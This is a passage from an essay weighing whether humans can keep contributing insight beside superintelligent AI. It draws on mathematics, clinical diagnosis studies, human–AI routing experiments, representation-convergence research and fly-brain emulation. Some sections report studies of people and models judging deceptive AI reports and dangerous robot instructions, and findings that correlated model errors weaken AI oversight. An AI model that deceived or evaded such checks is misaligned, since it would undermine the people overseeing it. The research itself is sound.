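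Experts have also been bad at predicting which ideas AI will lack. Terence Tao said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas nobody had linked before. Zador reports that in October Tao still thought the hypothesis was beyond current AI, and expected people and AI together to make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed new connections but no new type of mathematics.

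### Understanding and choice

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than the knowledge that a theorem is true. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a coffee break at a 2024 AI workshop where a group of participants agreed that they did not care whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem. They only wanted to read the proof, so a correct proof that nobody could read would not have satisfied them.

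Tao divides the solution of a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. In the last stage, which he calls canonicalization, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". He expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can take them through the later stages, and wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for this later work. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

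Part of the reason is that people learn from the way a proof is written. In a human paper, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark can show readers where the author struggled, and so where to slow down. Tao worries that AI will remove these clues by presenting easy and difficult steps in the same smooth style. Experienced mathematicians can also often sense whether a human argument is sound before they check it, from its strategy and its resemblance to earlier arguments. Tao and Tanya Klowden think an AI trained only to be formally correct could produce "odorless" proofs, which lack these signs and would teach readers little about the wider subject.

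These complaints about how AI systems write are fair, but developers can try to fix the problems, and Tao himself expects AI to get much better at exposition. Canonicalization may also depend less on people than he suggests, since Sernau used Claude to find a shorter arrangement of the Riemann proof within days. However well an AI explains the proof, though, a mathematician who wants to understand it still has to study it.

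Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and make human understanding part of what a proof is. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that mathematicians have traditionally valued proofs that they could share and understand. Such a proof lets a reader see for herself why a theorem holds, instead of taking someone's word for it. If a formal proof is too long to read, she must trust the checking software and the people who say it checked the right statement.

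That trust can be misplaced. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If a programmer accidentally allows zeros, the statement becomes false, and a computer could certify a proof of its opposite. With the Riemann proof, people guarded against this by comparing the short formal statement with the usual one. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* adds that several independently written programs accepted the proof, and that two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. So even someone who doesn't understand why the theorem is true has very good reason to believe it.

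De Toffoli and Duede's objection is strongest against the original 17 million lines. It applies less to the October proof, which experts explained within two weeks, or to Liu's written version. More importantly, if proof by definition requires human understanding, people are guaranteed a place in mathematics, but this doesn't show that they have ideas the AI lacks. If the AI finds every argument and people then learn them, people come to understand the mathematics without contributing any insight.

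Klowden and Tao compare human and artificial intelligence to two planets. People still care more about the Earth than about Mars, even though they know it isn't the centre of the universe. In the same way, mathematicians can value human understanding without claiming that it is superior. They may also have useful intuitions from sight, movement and everyday physics, which Klowden and Tao fear AI could crowd out. Such intuitions might lead to distinctive insight, but none of the main results of 2026 is known to have depended on them.

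The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman thinks the most important human role is deciding what mathematics is for. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, says that mathematicians used to leave much of this to a familiar standard, by which work mattered if it solved a hard problem or helped someone else solve one. Now that machines can produce proofs in quantity, people have to say openly which questions are worth asking. Some would accuse them of moving the goalposts, but Braverman replies that this is their job, just as appraisers would be right to lower the price of gold as soon as someone found a cheap way to make it.

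Braverman accepts that AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but insists that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". An AI indeed cannot decide this for mathematicians, but one that knew them well might predict which theorems they would find beautiful and suggest questions they would prefer to their own. They could still refuse its suggestions. Their role would rest on their authority over their own subject, and they would keep it even if the AI were better at judging what would interest them.

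Some choices do involve insight. Alpöge chose the toy setting because he thought it would lead to a proof. That prediction could have been wrong, and an AI could learn to make such predictions better than he does. But mathematicians who would rather understand prime numbers than the geometry of soap films are expressing what they want to know, and no proof could show that they have chosen wrongly.

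## Medical diagnosis by doctors and AI systems together

A weaker partner has less chance to contribute in medicine than in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, while a doctor faced with two conflicting diagnoses usually has to choose before anyone knows which is right. Researchers have measured both how much doctors can add to an AI's diagnoses and how much they lose by misusing its advice.

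### Pooling diagnoses of written cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses by doctors and language models for 2,133 short written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on such cases. One case describes a 40-year-old woman with a cough, a fever and chest pain that has been getting worse for two weeks. Her X-ray is normal, and the notes mention recent construction in Ohio.

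The platform held 40,762 answers to these cases from 3,669 doctors, most of them still in training. Each answer was a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Zöller and colleagues gave the same text to five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

To combine the lists, a program first matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis then earned 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate that kind of source had been on other cases. Suppose a model ranks pneumonia first and histoplasmosis, a fungal lung infection, second, while a doctor ranks histoplasmosis first and asthma second. With equal weights, histoplasmosis wins with 1.5 points, against 1 for pneumonia and 0.5 for asthma.

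Combining diagnoses from doctors and AI systems works when they tend to agree on the correct diagnosis but make different mistakes. The program uses a medical dictionary of more than 83,000 disorders, so two parties that err independently will rarely choose the same wrong one. In the study, two models chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a doctor did.

Adding a single doctor's list of diagnoses improved the results of every model, and of all five together, even though four of the five were more accurate than the average doctor. The best model gained least. It left the right diagnosis out of its top five in 34% of cases. An individual doctor listed it in about 30% of those cases, so one doctor could raise the model's score by at most about 10 percentage points. Doctors had more to gain from the model, which listed a diagnosis they had missed in about 25% of all cases.

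This is good evidence for premise 2, that different ways of working lead to different ideas, because the doctors and the models had read the same text. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the doctors were not far behind the models and, as a group, were ahead of them. The pooled answers of five doctors missed the right diagnosis in 22% of cases, compared with 28% for the pooled answers of the five models, according to a preprint of the study, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues, 2024).

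Other AI systems can supply some of the variety too. In the preprint, the best single model included the right diagnosis in its top five in 65.0% of cases, and the five models together did so in 71.8%. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports a larger gain, from an average of 59.0% for one model to 75.3% for three. But pooling the five models did not improve their first choice, which was right in 48.2% of cases, compared with 48.7% for the best model alone. Shared errors probably limited the benefit of pooling.

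Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics, partly because the platform's editors may favour cases that are interesting to teach. They also suggest that human intelligence may reduce the risks of language models in ways that technology alone never could. Their results can't support that claim about future technology, because all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

### When doctors read the AI's advice

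In practice, a doctor is more likely to read an AI's answer and then decide alone, and this has worked less well. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 and their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored both the doctors' reasoning and their final diagnosis.

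The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That figure comes from only 18 attempts, three at each of the six cases, and the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4. Nine of the 25 doctors with access to it had used it at most once before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed, none of which the trial tested. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

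GPT-4 helped doctors make treatment decisions in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial in which 92 doctors worked through five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that doctors with GPT-4 gained 6.5 percentage points and spent about two more minutes per case. The trial compared them with doctors who had no AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors added anything to what GPT-4 could do alone.

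Randomised trials lag behind the newest models. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial prompted by Goh and colleagues' result, still used GPT-4, customised to work through a case with the doctor. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* still described the 2023 experiment as the most rigorous test it had found of whether generative AI helps doctors with complex, open-ended reasoning. It is therefore uncertain how doctors would do with the best models of 2026. If those models do better alone than GPT-4 did, doctors who used them the way the 2023 group used GPT-4 would fall even further short of the AI alone.

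### Why pooling can help when advice does not

The two results are compatible. In the pooling study, the doctors answered without seeing the models' lists, so their errors stayed separate from the models', and a fixed formula set how much each answer counted. A doctor who reads an AI's answer has to judge in each case whether to trust it. The doctor may overrule the AI when it is right, follow it when it is wrong, or double-count evidence that both have used.

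To avoid these mistakes, doctors need some sign of when the AI is likely to be wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that such a sign can matter more than the AI's accuracy. Suppose a doctor has a 60% chance of being right on any case, and an AI is right in 80% of cases but always sounds equally confident. The doctor's best strategy is to follow the AI every time, which gives an accuracy of 80%.

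A second AI is right in only 78% of cases, but its confidence is a better guide to whether it is right. It is highly confident in 60% of cases and right in 98% of those. In the rest, it is right 48% of the time. A doctor who follows the AI when its confidence is high, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, will be right in about 83% of cases. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, 110 people had to identify the most common colour in a display of moving dots. Those whose AI gave more informative confidence scores made better decisions.

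The doctor is useful in this example only because the second AI's uncertain answers are less reliable than the doctor's. If even an AI's least certain answers were more reliable than the doctor's, a doctor who had to choose between the two should always choose the AI's.

Experiments outside medicine show a similar pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed more than 100 experimental studies and found that, on average, human-AI teams did worse than the better partner alone. Teams tended to beat the better partner when that was the human and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions. In 2026 Ferrario and colleagues still called complementarity difficult to achieve in experiments, though they cited some in which teams beat the AI.

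The second finding is discouraging for people who hope to help a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would nearly always be the better partner. But it could avoid many of the losses by combining their answers with its own.

### Choosing between people and AI, question by question

Another way to combine people and AI is routing, which means deciding for each question whose answer to use. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested routing on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 participants were paid online workers rather than specialists. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers used their most common answer.

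The human groups answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a system that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. People also complemented the AI models better than the models complemented each other. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, but 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

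Shi and colleagues tested routers in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and partners, and the routers achieved almost none of this potential. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after the results were known, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

Most of the routers relied on confidence, which was a poor guide. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking Sonnet the same question several times did not solve the problem. On 39 dangerous robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a router based on consistency chose Sonnet's wrong answer.

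Advice from the AI made people less useful as a check on it. Participants who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were correct on 20.6% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 36.7% without them. On the questions Sonnet got right, seeing its answers raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the average alone doesn't show the loss. Shi and colleagues could not establish that participants had been assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

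People still did better than Sonnet on some kinds of question. The table counts the questions that only one side got right:

| Kind of question | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks for a household robot | 48 | 2 |
| Safe tasks for a household robot | 1 | 15 |
| Honest reports in an insider-trading scenario | 31 | 2 |
| Deceptive reports in the same scenario | 0 | 4 |
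| Which of two nearly identical replies a user preferred | 42 | 25 |
| Which of two clearly different replies a user preferred | 28 | 75 |
| Cultural knowledge, where Sonnet marked several answers true | 96 | 23 |
| Cultural knowledge, where Sonnet marked one answer true | 20 | 133 |

Part of the human advantage comes from how readily each side refuses a task or suspects deception. People refused more of the robot tasks, including safe ones, and Sonnet was quicker to suspect deception, even in honest reports. Developers could adjust how readily a model does either. On the cultural questions, Sonnet often marked several answers as true, although 93% of the questions had exactly one true answer. Telling Sonnet this might remove much of the human lead on those questions. These differences between people and Sonnet look like differences in degree.

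In all eight question sets, people answered some questions correctly that both models got wrong. But Shi and colleagues had looked for sets on which an AI model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a set because the model did too well on it, and people would have had little to add on those questions.

### Missing information and missing insight

Ferrario and colleagues describe a distinction, drawn from earlier research, between partners with different information and partners with different capabilities. If a doctor smells alcohol on a patient's breath and the AI has only the blood tests, the doctor may reach a better diagnosis because the AI lacks information. If both have the same facts and only the doctor thinks of the right disease, the doctor has contributed insight. Sensors could supply the missing information in the first case, so only the second would support the argument for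 a lasting human role.

In Zöller and colleagues' study, the doctors and language models read the same case descriptions, so the doctors contributed something closer to insight than to extra information about the patient. This contribution may have come from experience rather than from the architecture of their brains, since doctors learn partly by treating patients, while language models learn mainly from text. A model trained on millions of patient records, including outcomes, might stop making some of the errors that doctors now correct. Comparing such a model with doctors on the same cases would help to separate the effect of experience from that of architecture.

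Written cases also leave out some of what doctors do. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in their cases, so GPT-4's score of 92% does not show that it could interview a patient. Someone had to learn about the construction in Ohio before any model could use that fact. Knowing what to ask can take insight, and written cases do not test this skill. An AI might learn it too. Early studies suggest that language models can take a patient's history, though Goh and colleagues want more thorough tests.

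Even if doctors kept some insight that an AI lacked, that insight would become harder to use as the AI improved. When the two disagreed, the doctor would be right less and less often, and identifying those cases would require a further test cheap enough to run for every disagreement.

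## How alike brains and artificial networks turn out to be

Doctors and language models learn from different experience, and people and AI systems differ in many other ways. The table compares rough figures for a person and a leading language model of 2026. A token is a word or part of a word.

| | A person | A leading language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Connections between neurons change mostly in response to local activity, and nobody knows the full rule | A program calculates how each connection affects the overall error, then adjusts them all |
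| Data | About 100 million words by age 13, plus sight, sound and touch | Tens of trillions of tokens, often with images |
| Energy | About 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for each of many chips |
| Speed | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A chip completes about two billion cycles a second |
| Working memory | Five to seven items | About a million tokens, enough for *War and Peace* |
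| Body | One, from birth | None, unless someone connects it to a robot |
| Lifespan | About 80 years | No fixed limit |
| Sharing what it has learned | By speaking, writing or showing | By copying the whole model |

People have some advantages over artificial networks. They learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs, and their brains use about as much power as a fridge bulb. They also keep learning all their lives, while the connections in most models stop changing once training ends.

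### Griffiths's argument from human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths (2020) argues that human thinking gets its character from limits on time, computation and communication. People have less than a million hours to learn, so they have to learn from few examples. Anyone who needed to see thousands of tigers before recognising one would not have survived. People also have only one brain each, so they break hard problems into parts. They cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals.

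AI systems can escape all of these limits. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens in 2020, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of non-stop speech. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, learned from about 36 trillion, which would take about 450,000 years at the same rate. Griffiths therefore expects "a flavor of intelligence that remains uniquely human", even next to superhuman machines.

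One of his examples is the Rubik's cube. Twenty moves are enough to solve any scrambled cube, but the shortest solutions follow no simple pattern, so a computer looks them up in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

An AI that has the table could still look for the booklet by restricting its own memory, or by making a smaller program work under that restriction, and keeping whatever methods turned up. Griffiths describes human problems as a subset of those a machine might face. He expects a machine with limits similar to ours, such as a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, to have similar characteristics. Engineers can also train a network on many small tasks until it learns new ones from few examples, much as evolution gave people a head start. Adding a limit is far easier than removing one, since people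 can't decide to have a larger working memory.

The same limits might not lead to the same ideas, though. Many different booklets could give a solution to the cube, and the ones people wrote also reflect human hands, eyes and evolutionary history. An AI might have to try many artificial limits before it found a particular human idea. That would take resources, so Griffiths's argument supports at most the claim that human ideas would be "too costly" for an AI to find, and only if the AI couldn't reach an equally good idea using fewer resources.

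### How researchers compare representations

Systems with different limits may still represent the world in similar ways. A network represents a photograph as a long list of numbers. Researchers compare two networks by looking at which photographs each one treats as similar, because the lists may differ in length and can't be compared directly.

Suppose two networks each pick the ten photos in a collection that are most similar to a photo of a terrier, and three photos appear in both sets. The score for the terrier is 0.3, and the networks' alignment is the average score over all the photos. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the language model captions instead of the photos.

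Other measures use the distances between every pair of photos, not just the nearest ones. Researchers can also apply these measures to brains by showing people the photos in a scanner and measuring how much the pattern of activity differs between photos.

### Whether capable networks converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on one shared representation of the world, whatever their design, data or training goal. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks represented photographs more similarly to one another. Better language models also had representations that more closely matched those of vision models, although they had learned only from text.

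Huh and colleagues explain the similarity by arguing that few representations work well for many tasks. A network can tell cats from cars by detecting wheels, but it has fewer options if it must also identify breeds and judge distances. Larger networks are also more likely to find a good representation, and training tends to favour simple ones.

They also show mathematically how pictures and text could lead to the same result. Some networks learn to make the similarity of two things match the logarithm of a ratio, which is how often the two occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If bread and butter each appear in 10% of scenes, chance alone would put them together in 1%. If they appear together in 5%, the ratio is 5 and the similarity is its natural logarithm, about 1.6. If every scene had exactly one photograph and one description, and neither left anything out, a network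 that learned from the photographs and one that learned from the descriptions would both arrive at this figure, apart from a constant.

Real pictures and sentences match less neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture cannot easily convey a belief in free speech, and words may not capture a total solar eclipse. They found that alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They also note that researchers often try to imitate human thinking, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

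Later work showed that part of the trend came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the photos, and measured the alignment that was left. After the correction, the trend largely disappeared from measures that use all the distances but remained in the nearest-neighbour measure.

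*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. For each model, the researchers connected all the items with links whose total length was as short as possible, then checked which links two models shared. More capable models generally shared more links, but the lengths of those links matched much less closely, like two maps that show the same roads but give different distances.

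*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raised a more serious objection. The original comparison of language and vision used only 1,024 captioned photos. In such a small collection, two models may pick the same closest match because nothing closer is available. With millions of photos, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about a car of the same make and model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the alignment between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

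*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that at least part of this fall is an effect of scale, since matching the ten nearest items out of millions is a much stricter test than matching the ten nearest out of 1,024. But in the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had alignments of 0.35 to 0.62, so the fall seems to reflect a real difference between learning from pictures and learning from text. Models trained either way form similar broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the items within each category differently. More detailed captions narrowed the gap, but only until they reached 100 to 250 words.

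Supporters of the hypothesis remain confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it says there is no consensus about what the models are converging on. The confidence seems justified for broad categories. Finer differences appear to depend more on what a network learns from than on who designed it, and an AI can learn from both sight and language, as people do.

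### Comparisons with brains and human judgements

Premise 2 would look weaker if capable networks were converging on the representation that people use. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that better vision models more closely resemble both each other and the human visual cortex. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) finds that vision and language models also become more similar to the brain as their performance rises, but that the gains in similarity get smaller.

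Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that as vision models became more accurate, they got better at predicting the activity of monkeys' visual neurons, until they could correctly label about 70% of the photos in a standard test. Beyond that point, more accurate models made worse predictions.

Linsley and colleagues also had people play a game in which they marked the parts of a picture that help identify an object. The most accurate models increasingly relied on other clues, such as the background or a watermark. But when the researchers trained models to use the parts people marked, the models made more human-like decisions and better predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons.

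It is hard to say which trend is right, because the studies used different models, brains and measures. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) adds that the standard methods cannot distinguish models that match the brain in different ways but get similar scores.

Researchers can also compare models' judgements of similarity with people's. In a common test, a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study of millions of such choices among 1,854 objects. The AI models' choices matched people's well and reflected categories that people would recognise, such as whether something is related to animals.

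How well a model matches people depends on how it learned. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025), vision models trained only on pictures matched human judgements little better than chance, while those also trained on labels or captions did better. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models on 66 dimensions drawn from 4.7 million human choices. The models then matched people's judgements and brain scans more closely, and still performed competitively on standard tests.

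### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Differences in representation matter to the argument only if they lead to different answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two observers tend to get the same questions wrong. It uses a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

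Two observers agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 2%, so they would agree on 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance by 6 percentage points out of a possible 26, which gives a kappa of 6/26, or 0.23.

Even a kappa as low as 0.23 greatly reduces what the weaker observer can add. Out of 100 questions, the stronger observer misses 10. If the two observers' errors were unrelated, the weaker one would get 8 of those 10 right, but with this kappa it gets only 5.

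In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that people and vision models made almost unrelated errors on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used kappa, which measures how far two viewers get the same pictures right and wrong and is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Kappa was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and a standard network. It was 0.71 between that network and another that its designers had modelled on the brain.

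The gap has since narrowed. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report values of 0.26 to 0.31 between people and three leading vision models on a wider set of altered pictures, compared with 0.43 between people. Blurring the pictures raised one model's value from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining it. The people had seen each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in much fine detail, so the blurring gave the model a similar limit. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as the human average.

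*HumanVQA* (2026) compared models and people on questions about pictures. The models that best matched the human consensus agreed with it at about 0.4. Individual people agreed with the other people at 0.51 to 0.63, or at 0.37 to 0.39 when they saw the pictures only briefly. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), agreement between pairs of people (kappa) ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so two people can agree as little as a person and a network do.

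A low kappa can also come from a gap in accuracy. In the example with 90% and 80%, the weaker observer must miss at least 10 questions that the stronger one gets right, so kappa can't exceed 0.62. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such gaps explain at least part of the low kappa between people and models. If an AI never made a mistake, everyone's kappa with it would be zero, and nobody would have anything to add. A low kappa is therefore encouraging for people only if the AI still makes a fair number of errors.

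### Sameness among AI models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

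When models make the same mistakes, it is less useful to ask several of them and take the most common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

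Models may also resemble each other on open questions, such as a request for a poem, which have no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that their responses are strikingly alike and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. The original work treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20–32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original work did so two to three times as often, so the shared prompt may not explain all of the similarity. Changing the prompts reliably made the responses more varied, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

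For now, the similarity between AI models strengthens the case for human help. A second model that repeats the first one's errors adds little, so a less accurate person who makes different errors may add more. In Shi and colleagues' tests, errors overlapped more between two models than between people and a model.

Models may be alike more because of how companies currently build them than because of any limit on artificial systems. Leading models have similar architectures, train on much of the same web text, and sometimes train on each other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with shared characteristics make more of the same errors. KataGo's weakness also persisted when its architecture changed but its training method stayed the same. More varied data and training might therefore make models' errors more varied, and a superintelligence could deliberately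 design varied minds.

Nobody has shown how much training models on different data would make their mistakes differ. Any system that learns from human writing, including a person, may be prone to some of the same wrong answers. If that training required poorer data, the models might also become less accurate.

### Whether a different mind is more useful

*Beneficial Misalignment* (Cheung, 2026), a post on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, argues that an AI may be more useful if it does not think like us. By "misalignment" Cheung means a different way of representing the world, not harmful goals. Cheung accepts that resembling the brain is a good sign while a system is no better than people, but argues that making a more capable system process information as people do could hold it back. One example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which had about a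 1-in-10,000 chance of coming from a human player and helped AlphaGo to win.

People and a superintelligence could each help the other by thinking differently, but people would benefit far more. In the earlier cargo example, where the human's errors are independent of the AI's and five times as large, blending in the AI's guess cuts the variance of the human's estimate by 96%, while blending in the human's guess cuts the variance of the AI's estimate by only 3.8%.

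Cheung's argument also gives engineers a reason not to make AI more human-like, even if they could. So differences between people and AI might last a long time without being differences in kind. An AI designed to be unlike people could still run a more human-like system whenever it needed one.

### Degree or kind

On balance, the measurements suggest that brains and artificial networks differ in degree rather than in kind. Training on blurred pictures, on human judgements of similarity and on marked-up photographs have each brought networks closer to people, without living tissue or a new kind of computer. Gaps remain, and they might include a difference that no training or redesign could remove, but there is no sign of one yet.

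The measurements cannot show whether two systems think the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list. People and an AI might likewise agree on every answer and still reason differently.

More importantly, nearly all these tests ask people and models to recognise things, compare them or choose between answers. Two mathematicians could give the same answer to every exam question and still try different approaches to an open problem. To find out whether people have distinctive insight, researchers could give the same unsolved problems to people and to a varied set of AI models, working separately. They could then record every promising idea and count how many attempts the models needed to reach each human idea.

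## Copying the fly brain, and what reverse-engineering the human brain would change

If brains and artificial networks differ only in degree, engineers could in principle build a machine that works like a brain. They have come closest with the fruit fly, whose brain is small enough to map completely.

### Mapping a fly's wiring

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers harden a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people have to check the results.

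The first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing by hand with coloured pens. The work has since become much faster (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Checking a map of a female fly's brain took about 19 minutes per neuron, or 33 years of one person's time in all.

On 3 September 2026 Google, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and their partners published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and more neurons than any earlier brain map (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes or antennae to the neurons that move the legs. The Transmitter's *Local circuit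 loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map, which traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not all the signals that pass between them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated neurons in a worm's head and measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their direct connections.

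### The fly that Eon Systems simulated

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company mainly combined models that researchers had already published.

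The brain model dates from 2024. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, built it with colleagues from the female fly's wiring, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron works like a leaky bucket that tips over when it is full. Signals from other neurons raise or lower its voltage, which also drains back towards its resting level. If *V* is the voltage above that level, then between firings

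d*V*/d*t* = −*V*/*τ* + input,

where *τ* sets how slowly the voltage drains. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* drops back to zero.

The effect of one neuron on another depends on the number of connections between them, whether they excite or inhibit, and a strength *W*. The wiring map supplies the number, and a program predicts from the microscope images which neurons excite and which inhibit. If *W* is 0.3 millivolts, a neuron with ten exciting connections to another raises that neuron's voltage by about 3 millivolts each time it fires, and one with four inhibiting connections lowers it by 1.2 millivolts.

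*W* is the same for every connection in the brain, and it was the only number Shiu and colleagues had to fit. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar sensors were stimulated 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

Despite having so little to adjust, the model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming. In some of those experiments, researchers silenced particular neurons in living flies to see whether the behaviour stopped. This agreement is good evidence that wiring determines much of a simple reflex. But the 91% figure is for the 2024 brain model, which had no body, not for the fly in Eon's video. Schons also points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of the simulated brain stayed silent during the tests.

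Eon had to add a good deal to turn this brain model into a moving fly:

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring | A scan of a real fly's brain |
| Strength of connections | One number for the whole brain, fitted to feeding |
| Vision | A separate model, trained to detect motion |
| Body | An X-ray scan of a real fly, with 87 joints |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
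| Link between brain activity and movement | Largely Eon's own choices |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

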